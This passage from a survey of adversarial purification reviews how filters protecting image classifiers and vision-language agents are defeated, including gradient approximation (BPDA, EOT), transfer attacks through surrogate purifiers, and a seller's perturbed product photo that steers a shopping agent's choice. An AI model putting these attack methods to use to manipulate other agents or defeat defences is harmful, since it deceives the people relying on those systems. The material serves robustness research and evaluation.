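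If a filter changes images more than this, the attacker can replace the identity with another smooth function that resembles the filter. The attacker has to use this replacement only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used one on both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If t stands for the filter with one particular draw of its random numbers, the attack uses the identity

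∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

and estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients from several draws. A perturbation that works on average over the draws will probably also work on the one the system happens to make. Each extra draw adds another run of the filter and the classifier to every step.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

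- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model beats one with full access.
- Random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%.

The last sign still appears in careful work. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), two purifiers for AI agents kept 30% and 35% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 128/255, although this test covered only ten web pages.

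Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still get its robustness from bad gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

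### The filters of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those failed completely and one partly. Four of the seven were filters:

| Filter | Dataset | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy in the re-test | Technique |
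| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image transformations, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | not given | 55% | BPDA |

The designers of the random resizing filter had dismissed an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible". The re-test used such an attack, and it succeeded on every image, even though a success required the system to give the attacker's chosen label ten times out of ten. PixelDefend's designers had also ruled out an attack through the whole filter because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but BPDA avoided both problems.

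Defense-GAN held up best because its filter was imprecise. The defence assumes that generated images are safe, but Athalye and colleagues found images the generator could produce that looked like the originals and fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the filter would have passed these images through unchanged. The real one searched imprecisely and altered them, which spoiled the attack, and a second attack with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. The images they found are direct evidence against the theory that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, at least for the manifold that a generator learns.

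Two more filters appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR that year. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) replaced random pixels with nearby ones, mostly outside the regions that matter for the label, and then smoothed the result. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues trained a denoiser to make the classifier respond to the denoised image as it does to the clean one. They won first place in a NIPS competition on defences.

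Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced both pixel deflection and the denoiser to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, smaller than the original papers had considered. The attack on pixel deflection required BPDA. The prize-winning denoiser was smooth and had no randomness, so it didn't obfuscate gradients and unmodified PGD was enough to defeat it. Its designers acknowledged that they had tested it only against attackers who didn't know it was there.

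### Diffusion purifiers since 2023

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test. Computing a gradient through a chain of denoising steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives an example in which a 2 GB diffusion model needs up to 25 GB of memory for five steps. At that rate, DiffPure's 100 steps would take several hundred gigabytes.

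Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate results by solving a second equation backwards. This saves memory but depends on an accurate numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes the perturbation on this shorter process and uses it against the full one.

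With a 200-step PGD attack that averaged 20 draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate process. Lee and Kim found similar drops for other filters:

| Filter | BPDA | AutoAttack | Strongest attack through the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier of the same kind | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
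| GDMP, a diffusion purifier with guidance | 75.59% | not given | 24.06% |
| DISCO, a denoiser that isn't a diffusion model | 47.18% | not given | 0.00% |

BPDA, which broke the filters of 2018, was now the weakest test. DiffPure's accuracy was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and ADP's was 26 points higher. LoRID's 54.14% result on CIFAR-10 was also measured with AutoAttack, so it is probably too high, but it is unclear by how much.

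Weak tests can also lead a designer to pick the wrong settings. GDMP uses guidance, which pulls each denoising step back towards the submitted image to preserve its content. In Lee and Kim's tests, guidance based on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% and barely changed robust accuracy under BPDA. But under PGD with gradients through the filter, it reduced robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%. Guidance presumably preserves the perturbation along with the image's content.

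Purification could weaken a robust classifier. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of one adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Stalder and colleagues found the opposite, but their networks, unlike this one, had trained with the filter in place.

Later tests broadly confirmed the lower figure for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed. DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41.02% and 45.83%, depending on how it denoised, and Liu and colleagues' baseline was 47.27%. Three groups using somewhat different methods put it in the forties, well below the original 70.64%.

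*DiffAttack* (2023) varied how much noise the purifier adds and found that moderate amounts gave the most robustness. One reason it gives is that less noise means a shorter process, which makes the attacker's gradients easier to compute. If so, some of the extra robustness from a longer process may only reflect how hard those gradients are to compute.

Averaging the gradients over all draws can also give the attacker an ineffective direction, according to Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *DiffHammer*. Their attack therefore concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit. They also criticised the usual practice of testing each attacked image only once, since a real attacker may be able to submit it again.

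Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the high robustness reported for diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once. They found small bugs in earlier implementations that made the attacks look less effective than they were. For example, a widely used library rounds the times at which it calls the denoiser, so the backward pass could evaluate the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Other implementations ignored the gradient that flows through guidance or averaged too few draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues averaged up to 128 on CIFAR-10. With the corrected gradients, standard attacks beat those designed specifically for diffusion purifiers.

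They report that robustness falls below 17.19% when an attack counts as successful if any one of several purifications fails. That number isn't comparable with the 46.84% above, which comes from single purifications. A system that resists an attack 84% of the time with one purification will resist it ten times in a row only about 17% of the time. Which measure is more realistic depends on the application. A login system can block someone after a few failed attempts, but Kassis and colleagues point out that people who send spam or phishing messages can retry as often as they like.

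Their theorem shows that a gradient attack optimises the whole chain, including the denoiser, although the denoiser's stored weights never change. This is a more detailed version of the point that f(g(x)) is one model. They describe the result more broadly, saying that it refutes the theory behind diffusion purification because the attack targets the denoiser and makes it produce adversarial images. But the theorem sets no limit on how much accuracy an attacker can remove within a given budget, so the experiments have to show how much damage follows.

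A majority vote over several purified copies gave partial protection against norm-bounded attacks. To defeat the vote, Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for attacking image watermarks. It shifts neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth changes that survive in most of the purified copies. Robustness then fell to about 0%, even with the vote. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, while its proposed purifier remained substantially more robust.

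The smooth attack limits how different the altered image looks from the original, not the largest change to a pixel, so these zeros don't show that accuracy is zero at 8/255. An operator may not care about the distinction, because an image that looks normal and gets the wrong label is a failure under either measure. More re-tests are likely, since *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides exact gradients within limited memory for purifiers based on diffusion models or energy-based models.

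### If the attacker has no access to the filter

White-box tests give the attacker everything except the random numbers, but real attackers usually have less. In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) distinguish attackers by where they can alter an image: after the filter, between the camera and the filter, or in the scene before the camera records it. They attacked a traffic-sign classifier, trying for example to make it read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Simple averaging filters undid three common attacks whenever the attacker had to alter the image before it reached the filter.

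But Khalid and colleagues then built an attack that accounted for the filter, and it caused errors with the filter running. The attacker only had to predict what the filter would do, without changing it.

Athalye and Carlini argue that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful." An oblivious attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had introduced this extremely weak opponent to show that some defences failed even against it. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. In the experience of Athalye and Carlini, schemes that fail against attackers with full access also tend to fail against those with less. "Not useful" is too strong for an operator who worries only about people reusing old perturbations, but it is fair for a filter that its makers offer as general protection.

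### If attacking the filter costs too much

*Keep It Real* (2025) notes that diffusion models usually take about ten times as much compute to run as learned compression models, which also makes diffusion models harder to attack. It adds that a well-designed attack with enough resources should still get past them.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a system that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for a single valuable target. The extra time could still deter someone who has to alter millions of images, but then the claim should be about how long an attack takes, not about robust accuracy.

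Attacks also take less compute than they used to. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate attack that takes 2.3 minutes per image. It makes 40 steps with five draws each and denoises in three steps, for a total of 600 runs of the denoiser, plus the backward passes. A purifier that denoises in 150 steps uses as many runs to clean four images. The operator has to purify every input, while the attacker can run the attack only on the images worth attacking.

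A purifier that takes a lot of computation to attack can have a good record partly because few people have tested it properly. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its defence with BPDA and EOT instead of full gradients, which would take too much computation. It also leaves one rival purifier out of the adaptive test because that purifier needs three diffusion passes each time, and assumes it would behave like DiffPure.

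### Filters designed to resist BPDA

Another response is to build a filter that BPDA can't approximate. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues set three requirements for such a filter in *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*. It should leave the classifier's answers on clean images unchanged, it should have no usable gradient, and no smooth function should approximate it well enough to replace it on the backward pass.

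Their filter first compresses the image much as JPEG does, then drops and displaces pixels at random. The classifier does not need retraining. They assume that the attacker knows everything except the random numbers. An attack combining BPDA with EOT succeeded on fewer than 7% of 100 images after 10,000 rounds, which took dozens of GPU hours.

That is a much harder test than most filters from the period had faced, but it has three limits. The 7% covers only targeted attacks, which have to produce one chosen wrong label. Qiu and colleagues say the filter would handle untargeted attacks similarly, but those are easier for the attacker. Extra rounds also help little if the gradient points the wrong way, so 10,000 rounds of an attack the filter was built to resist may reveal less than 100 rounds of a better one. Finally, an attack can avoid approximating the filter's gradient by relying on queries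 or using a perturbation computed on another filter.

The first and third requirements are also hard to meet together. BPDA works well when a filter's output is close to its input, so a filter that BPDA can't approximate has to change images considerably. A classifier that wasn't trained on such images is likely to lose accuracy.

### When many systems share a weakness

An attacker who defeats a filter once may be able to reuse the work against other systems it protects. Lee and Kim found early evidence of this. In their test, the attacker used one of the two common ways of running a diffusion model's denoising process, DDPM and DDIM, and the defender used the other. At the smaller of two noise levels, this mismatch raised robust accuracy only from 44.77% to 46.68% for a DDPM purifier and from 37.15% to 40.51% for a DDIM purifier.

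Wang and colleagues tested the idea on eight quite different filters, each placed in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. They computed the perturbations through a ninth filter, a surrogate DDIM purifier with three denoising steps. The attacker could not query the defended systems or see their gradients. The attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with EOT, with nothing added to help it transfer.

The table shows the percentage of 500 images that each system got wrong at a budget of 4/255. The first column gives errors without an attack. The BPDA attack used the same surrogate but treated its slope as 1.

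| Filter | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA and EOT | PGDTransfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (local averaging) | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
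| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |
| Average of the eight | 7.3 | 16.5 | 47.6 | 79.5 |

The last five filters are diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4% for PGDTransfer, which includes the undefended classifier (87.6%). Without it, the average is 79.5%.

Most of these filters would have looked excellent if they had been tested only against attacks that ignored them. SSNI had the fewest errors without an attack and only 6.2% under ordinary PGD, but it failed on 91.2% of the images once the attacker used a different purifier as a stand-in. BPDA was much less effective against most of the diffusion purifiers because, as Wang and colleagues explain, these purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so treating them as if they returned their input gives a poor gradient.

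### How far the controls go

To avoid exaggerating transfer, Wang and colleagues based their claims on a perturbation budget of 4/255. Researchers often test transfer at 16/255, where a perturbation can damage an image so much that any model would have trouble classifying it. PGDTransfer fooled every system on every image at that budget. They also ran a targeted attack at 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. It succeeded 82.3% of the time on average, again counting the undefended classifier, compared with 13.3% for ordinary PGD.

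Another precaution seems to have failed, though this had little effect on the results. The test reportedly used only images that every system classified correctly before the attack, yet the filtered systems got between 2.2% and 13.0% of them wrong. Chance could explain this for the random purifiers, but not for JPEG or the mean filter, which always give the same output for the same image. Subtracting all of these errors would still leave an average attack success rate of about 72%.

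To look for a common cause, Wang and colleagues mapped each filter's sensitivity. They added random patterns of plus or minus 16/255 to an image and recorded how the filter's output changed at every position. A position counts as purified if the output hardly changes, and as smoothed if it always changes in the same direction, whatever the sign of the noise. Otherwise it counts as sensitive, meaning an attacker can still influence it. The maps were positively correlated for every pair of filters, which they interpreted as a shared weakness.

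The maps are weaker evidence than the attacks. The similarity score codes the labels as +1 and −1, so two filters that each mark 80% of positions as sensitive and 20% as smoothed would average 0.36 even if the positions they marked were unrelated. Comparing the maps with shuffled ones would show how much of the similarity comes from marking the same positions and how much comes only from similar totals.

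The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Perturbations computed through the mean filter fooled the system with that filter every time, but fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Those computed through the Gaussian filter fooled DiffPure 7.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter leaves the attacker many usable positions, so the perturbation relies on some that a stronger filter will suppress, while a strong surrogate forces the attack onto the positions that remain. The surrogate doesn't have to imitate its target closely. Perturbations computed through a surrogate with a single denoising step still fooled DiffPure 57.6% of the time.

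The largest limitation is that the surrogate and the target always had the same classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since the weak surrogates had it too and failed against DiffPure. That is true, but the attack may still need a shared classifier to work.

Their other experiments give reason for doubt. At 4/255, ordinary PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended architectures only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best specialised transfer attack reached 14.3%. Changing the classifier may therefore stop many attacks that still transfer when only the filter changes. But a perturbation that has to survive a purifier may depend less on the details of one classifier and so transfer better. Testing this would require keeping the purifier fixed and changing the classifier, as happens when one filter serves many models.

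The surrogate was also similar to several of its targets, adding the same amount of noise as four of the five diffusion purifiers. The fifth, MimicDiffusion, was still wrong on 80.8% of the images, but ordinary PGD had also affected it more than the other diffusion purifiers. LoRID is on the list of known purifiers, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in the eight they attacked. It uses short loops instead of one long pass, so the result for DiffPure may not apply to it.

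### Secret and randomly switched filters

These results weaken the case for keeping a filter secret. The operator can hide the exact settings, but the general methods are public, and a public purifier may be similar enough to the hidden one for an attacker to use in its place. The attacker still needs a classifier similar to the hidden one, and it is unknown how similar it must be. If the operator puts a public filter in front of a public classifier, which is the easiest form of plug-in use, the attacker has very little to guess.

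Secret random numbers are different because the system draws new ones for every input, so an old draw is useless to the attacker. Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which they revealed the noise to the attacker, showed how much a diffusion purifier depends on this secrecy. PGDTransfer never learns the target's random numbers, but averaging over five draws of its own raised its success against DiffPure to 63.6%, from 49.0% with a single draw.

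Some operators might instead choose a filter at random for each input. If they picked evenly among the eight in the table, PGDTransfer would succeed on about 79.5% of the images, compared with 58.0% if they always used ContrastDiff. Random selection would make this attack more successful because most of the other filters are weaker. It would help only if the filters failed on different perturbations, and even then, an attacker who could resubmit the image would need only one filter to fail.

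Using several filters in sequence might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier defence that applies five to ten functions chosen at random from a set of 25, and it withstood a stronger version of BPDA. But a long random sequence alters the image a good deal. Athalye and colleagues also warn that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

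## Whether a filter made for image classification works for other visual tasks

In most tests so far, the model had to name the main object in a photograph. A photograph of a dog can lose a lot of detail and still be recognizable as a dog. Other visual tasks depend on fine details, such as the digits in a price, a small lesion in a scan or the edge of a thin pole.

### The task decides what counts as noise

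A filter that removes anything must return nearly the same output for some inputs that differ. This is harmless when those inputs have the same right answer, which depends on the task. For example, suppose two photographs of a shop window differ only in one digit of a price tag, and a filter blurs that digit away. A model that labels scenes can still label both photographs correctly, but a model that reads prices can't get both right.

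A filter can't preserve the details a task needs by removing only small changes. Suppose a lesion appears in a greyscale scan as a 5-by-5-pixel spot that differs from its surroundings by a tenth of the brightness range. The spot has an L2 length of 0.5. An attack that changes every pixel of a 224-by-224 scan by 4/255 of that range has an L2 length of about 3.5, so the attack the filter should remove is about seven times as large as the spot it should keep.

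The definition of robustness has the same problem. It requires the answer to stay the same for every change within the budget, which makes sense only if no such change alters the correct answer. A radius of 0.5 is small for ImageNet photographs, but a system with a certified radius above 0.5 at the healthy scan will also classify the scan with the spot as healthy, even if the spot changes the correct diagnosis.

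Segmentation models outline each object and are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. If filtering makes a model miss one pixel on every side of an object, the IoU is still 0.98 for a 200-by-200-pixel object but drops to about 0.5 for a pole 4 pixels wide.

### One purifier for three tasks

The best early case for transfer between tasks comes from Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They argued that adversarial training ties protection to one task, because a robust classifier needs further training before it can serve as part of a detector. Their purifier, NRP, learns without labels:

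1. Take a clean photograph x and add a little random noise.
2. Adjust the noisy copy, within a fixed budget, to make VGG, an existing image classifier, respond to it as differently as possible from x. The quantity to maximise is the distance between F(x) and F(x′), where F is the output of one of VGG's middle layers.
3. Train the purifier to turn x′ back into an image whose F is close to that of x. Smaller terms in the loss reward similar pixels and realistic texture.

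Naseer and colleagues found that attacks that transfer well between networks also strongly distort these middle-layer responses. A purifier that restores the responses should help any model that relies on similar features, whatever its task. However, the purifier's training still involves classification indirectly, because VGG learned its features by classifying ImageNet.

NRP was tested with an Inception-ResNet classifier and with Mask R-CNN, which finds objects and outlines them. The attacker computed the perturbations on other networks, without taking the filter into account. The classification columns below show accuracy, and the others show mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the network misses objects or reports false ones. The attack budget is 16/255.

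| Filter | Classification, clean | Attacked | Detection, clean | Attacked | Segmentation, clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.8 | 30.9 | 59.9 | 8.1 | 56.8 | 7.3 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97.6 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 11.9 | 54.4 | 11.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 94.1 | 21.7 | 39.7 | 15.1 | 37.1 | 14.0 |
| NRP | 95.6 | 96.0 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 47.3 |

JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered scores on clean images by 3.7 points in classification, 20.2 in detection and 19.7 in segmentation, so testing only classification would have badly underestimated the damage. Under attack, the classifier did worse with JPEG than with no filter, while Mask R-CNN did slightly better.

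NRP did far better on all three tasks, though the drop in its score on clean images also rose, from 2.2 points in classification to 5.5 in the other two. The result has several gaps as evidence that NRP works across tasks. Mask R-CNN performs detection and segmentation from the same internal features, so the three tasks involve only two networks. Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on photographs from MS-COCO, a collection they also used to test Mask R-CNN elsewhere in the paper, so the test images probably resembled the training images. The segmentation score may also be lenient, because a version they describe for the same network counts an object as found at an IoU of 0.5. The outline of a 200-by-200-pixel object could then shrink by 29 pixels on every side and still count.

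NRP was tested against an informed attacker only on classification. The attacker trained a similar purifier, used BPDA to attack through it, and succeeded 19.6% of the time on one classifier, compared with 74.2% when no purifier was in place. This was a reasonable test in 2020, but Wang and colleagues later had much more success than BPDA against most filters, so the 19.6% figure probably overstates NRP's protection.

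### An attack on agents that shop

Vision-language models now operate computers by reading screenshots and returning clicks. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attack an agent that must choose one of five products on a shop page. The attacker is a seller who controls only one product photograph, which covers about 6.7% of the page, and may change each of its pixels by at most 8/255. The seller doesn't know where the photograph will appear or which products will surround it.

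Because the position varies, the attacker can't aim for a particular click. The attack, PRAC, works on the model's attention instead, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. It maximises the average of

log(attention on the target photograph / attention on the whole page)

over positions, competing products and the parts of the model that look at images. On Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the agent chose the attacker's product 93.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% without the attack. The average over four models and several prompts was 83.7%. The perturbations also worked on some fine-tuned versions of the attacked models, but hardly at all on two proprietary ones.

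Seip and Hein report that JPEG and blur substantially reduced the attack's success, but that including JPEG in the attack's optimisation restored much of it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* quotes the figures for Qwen3-VL. JPEG at quality 75 cut the success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the rate without an attack, and optimising through JPEG raised it to 53.3%.

Seip and Hein also object that JPEG and blur change the image far more than the attacker is allowed to. This objection is weak because an operator doesn't need to hide the filter and should care only about how much it reduces performance on clean images. Seip and Hein don't consider diffusion purifiers further because they regard them as untested on screens and too slow to run at every step. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests these purifiers on screens and reports how long they take to run.

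### Reading text through a purifier

The study uses Qwen3-VL-8B for two tasks. In TextVQA, the model answers questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a sign. In the shop task, it has to pick the requested product from five cards on a 960-by-540-pixel page. Attackers know the model and the task but not the filter, except in a separate adaptive test.

The main purifier is Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion method that adds more noise where an image model's internal activity is strongest. Its usual version takes 200 denoising steps, and a short version, DC-4, takes four. The other two purifiers, SSNI and Fu and colleagues' DiffCAP, set the amount of noise based on the input. SSNI estimates a noise level for each image.

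Diffusion models take images of a fixed size, here 256 by 256 pixels, and DC's original software resizes every input to fit. Shrinking the shop page to that size would reduce a letter 8 pixels wide to about 2 pixels. The researchers therefore also cut the input into overlapping 256-pixel tiles, purified each at full resolution and blended them back together.

The table shows how much the filter lowers accuracy on clean TextVQA inputs, in percentage points. A draw is a single random purification. The "mean" rows give the average drop from one draw, and the "vote" rows give the drop when using the most common answer across several draws.

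| Purifier | Input | Draws | Clean cost | Clean cost, held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC-4 | resized | vote of 8 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| DC-4 | tiles | mean of 4 | 10.8 | not given |
| DC-4 | tiles | vote of 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| DC, 200 steps | tiles | mean of 4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| SSNI | tiles | vote of 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP | tiles | vote of 8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Comparing 35.7 with 4.0 slightly exaggerates the effect of resizing, because the 4.0 also comes from a larger vote. But a single draw at full resolution, with no vote, still lost only 10.8 points, so resizing accounts for most of the loss.

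One draw of DC-4 on a TextVQA photograph took 1.41 seconds on an Nvidia H100, so a vote over 20 draws would take about 28 seconds if they ran one after another. The 200-step version took 63.7 seconds per draw and, draw for draw, was no more accurate than DC-4 on clean images.

DC-4 did worse on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With resizing, it lowered the model's score by 58.8 points. Tiling at full resolution reduced that loss by 32.3 points, which still left a loss of about 26.5. Tiling beat resizing on both models, but a filter that lowers one model's score by 4 points and a closely related model's by 26.5 is hard to call plug-in. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered the second model's score by about 2 points or less.

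DC-4 preserved most of Qwen3-VL's ability to read under attacks of 8/255 that did not account for the filter. On 126 photographs that the model could handle before the attack, it scored 87.6 with DC-4, 84.7 with SSNI, 60.6 with DiffCAP, 57.1 with JPEG at quality 20, and 22.8 with no filter.

### Choosing a product through a purifier

In the shop task, the attacker changes each pixel in the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times the limit used in PRAC. People can see such a change, but two annotators still recognised the products at least as accurately as in clean photographs. The attacker "web-hardened" some of the perturbations by optimising them to survive random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur, which a photograph might undergo when a seller uploads it.

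Comparing filters fairly is difficult because any filter can gain robustness by distorting the image more. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. The researchers therefore compared each purifier with each kind of simple filter at the setting that lowered clean accuracy the most without exceeding the purifier's loss.

DC-4 lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and kept 85.0% accuracy against the web-hardened perturbations. The best simple filter with a similar loss of clean accuracy kept 40.0%. With only 60 attacked pages, the 95% interval for the 45-point gap runs from 30.8 to 55.8 points. The losses of clean accuracy are uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so the match is approximate. However, even JPEG at quality 10 scored well below DC-4, so a small mismatch wouldn't change the result.

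The next table uses the worst result for each page from a larger set of eight perturbations (five low-frequency and three web-hardened). Without a filter, these perturbations steered the agent to the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28%.

| Filter | Clean cost | Accuracy, attacker ignores the filter | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Seconds per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
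| DC, 200 steps | 3.0 | 88.3% | not tested | 45.57 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 1.05 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% | not given |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% | not given |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 30.0% (20 pages) | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 10.0% (20 pages) | 0.57 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% | not given |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% | not given |

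DC-4's 87.5% against all eight perturbations is higher than its 85.0% against three of them. That can't happen if both figures use the same random draws, so the researchers presumably used different draws for each.

DiffCAP, which RISE presents as a plug-in, barely improved on having no filter. The attack budget was far larger than those DiffCAP was designed for, so this doesn't contradict its designers' results. But it shows that a filter can preserve accuracy on clean inputs simply because it does very little. SSNI should add more noise to attacked images, but its estimate rose by only about 1% on low-frequency perturbations. A fixed noise level that lost the same accuracy on clean inputs kept 75.0%, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. DC's attention mask didn't clearly help either, since removing it changed accuracy under attack by only 3.3 points, within the margin of error.

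On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with newly computed perturbations, DC-4 kept 78.3% against the web-hardened attacks, compared with 28.3% for the best matched simple filter. It lowered performance on clean shop pages by 2.5 points. These results carried over well to the second model, unlike the performance loss on TextVQA.

### Attackers who guess or know the filter

An attacker can weaken a simple filter without knowing its exact setting. When the attacker hardened perturbations only against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy on TextVQA. Adding a perturbation hardened on qualities down to 10 reduced this to 57.1%. Accuracy also depended on the attack in the shop. When the researchers ran PRAC on their own pages, JPEG and blur kept at least 95% accuracy, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against web-hardened perturbations. A result like "JPEG stops this attack" may therefore depend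 more on the attacker's preparation than on JPEG.

In the adaptive test, the attacker computed gradients through the purifier on the page itself, averaging over two random draws at each of 60 steps. DC-4 fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. Raising the noise outside DC's mask added 23 points under this attack but made almost no difference against attackers who ignored the filter. The added noise also lowered performance on clean inputs by a further 2.3 points, so an operator who ran only the easier test would have had no reason to use it.

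*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* treats these adaptive figures as upper bounds, and its own checks suggest that the true values could be much lower. On 20 pages, the fixed-noise purifier's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% when the attack ran for 180 steps with a restart, so 60 steps had not been enough. On the same pages, DC-4 still had 97.5% accuracy after 60 adaptive steps, which is higher than its accuracy on the full 60 pages against attacks that ignored it. Those 20 pages may have been easier, or the check may have left out the low-frequency version of the attack. But it is also a common sign of poor gradients when an attack that accounts for the defense does worse than one that ignores it.

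The timings only partly resolve the objection about speed. The shop result combines four draws, so purifying one page with DC-4 takes about four seconds if the draws run in sequence. That may be acceptable for a purchase, but the delay adds up if the agent takes a new screenshot after every click.

### The pixels that carry the answer

A filter can't protect a model by purifying only the parts of an image that the task doesn't need, even though this would reduce the accuracy lost on clean images. Attacks can target the parts the task does need. Blanking the photograph of the requested product reduced the agent's accuracy to 21%, about the level of guessing, while blanking another product's photograph left it at 93.5%. On TextVQA, attacks confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for attacks on other regions of equal area. The letter attacks had more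 steps, but they still succeeded on 50% of images when the number of steps was the same.

On pages that had not been attacked, purifying only the product photographs reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else barely reduced it. An operator can leave the background unfiltered, but that saves no accuracy, because the attacker and the filter both change the few pixels that determine the answer.

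From these results the study draws three requirements for a purifier in front of an agent:

1. It should run at the input's own resolution, and its makers should measure the clean cost on the part of the input that decides the answer, combining random draws as the agent will.
2. It should withstand perturbations hardened against web processing without having to estimate where they are or how strong they are.
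3. It should hold up against attackers who know it, and beat simple filters at matched clean cost.

The rule against estimating is the least certain of these because it rests on the failure of two methods on one kind of shop page, and a better estimator might succeed. The study's narrower version is easier to defend. It says that any estimator must outperform a fixed noise level that reduces performance on clean inputs by the same amount.

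### A purifier built to remove protection

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a purifier, EditorClean, to remove the kind of protective perturbation that Chen and colleagues filtered out of people's photographs. Zhao and colleagues then tested EditorClean as a defence for a classifier.

EditorClean starts from FLUX.1-fill-dev, an image-editing model with 12 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 2,000 images with added Gaussian noise, paired with the clean originals and an instruction to reproduce the scene without the noise. To filter an image, EditorClean adds fresh noise and uses the model to redraw it. Training requires no protected images or knowledge of the protection method.

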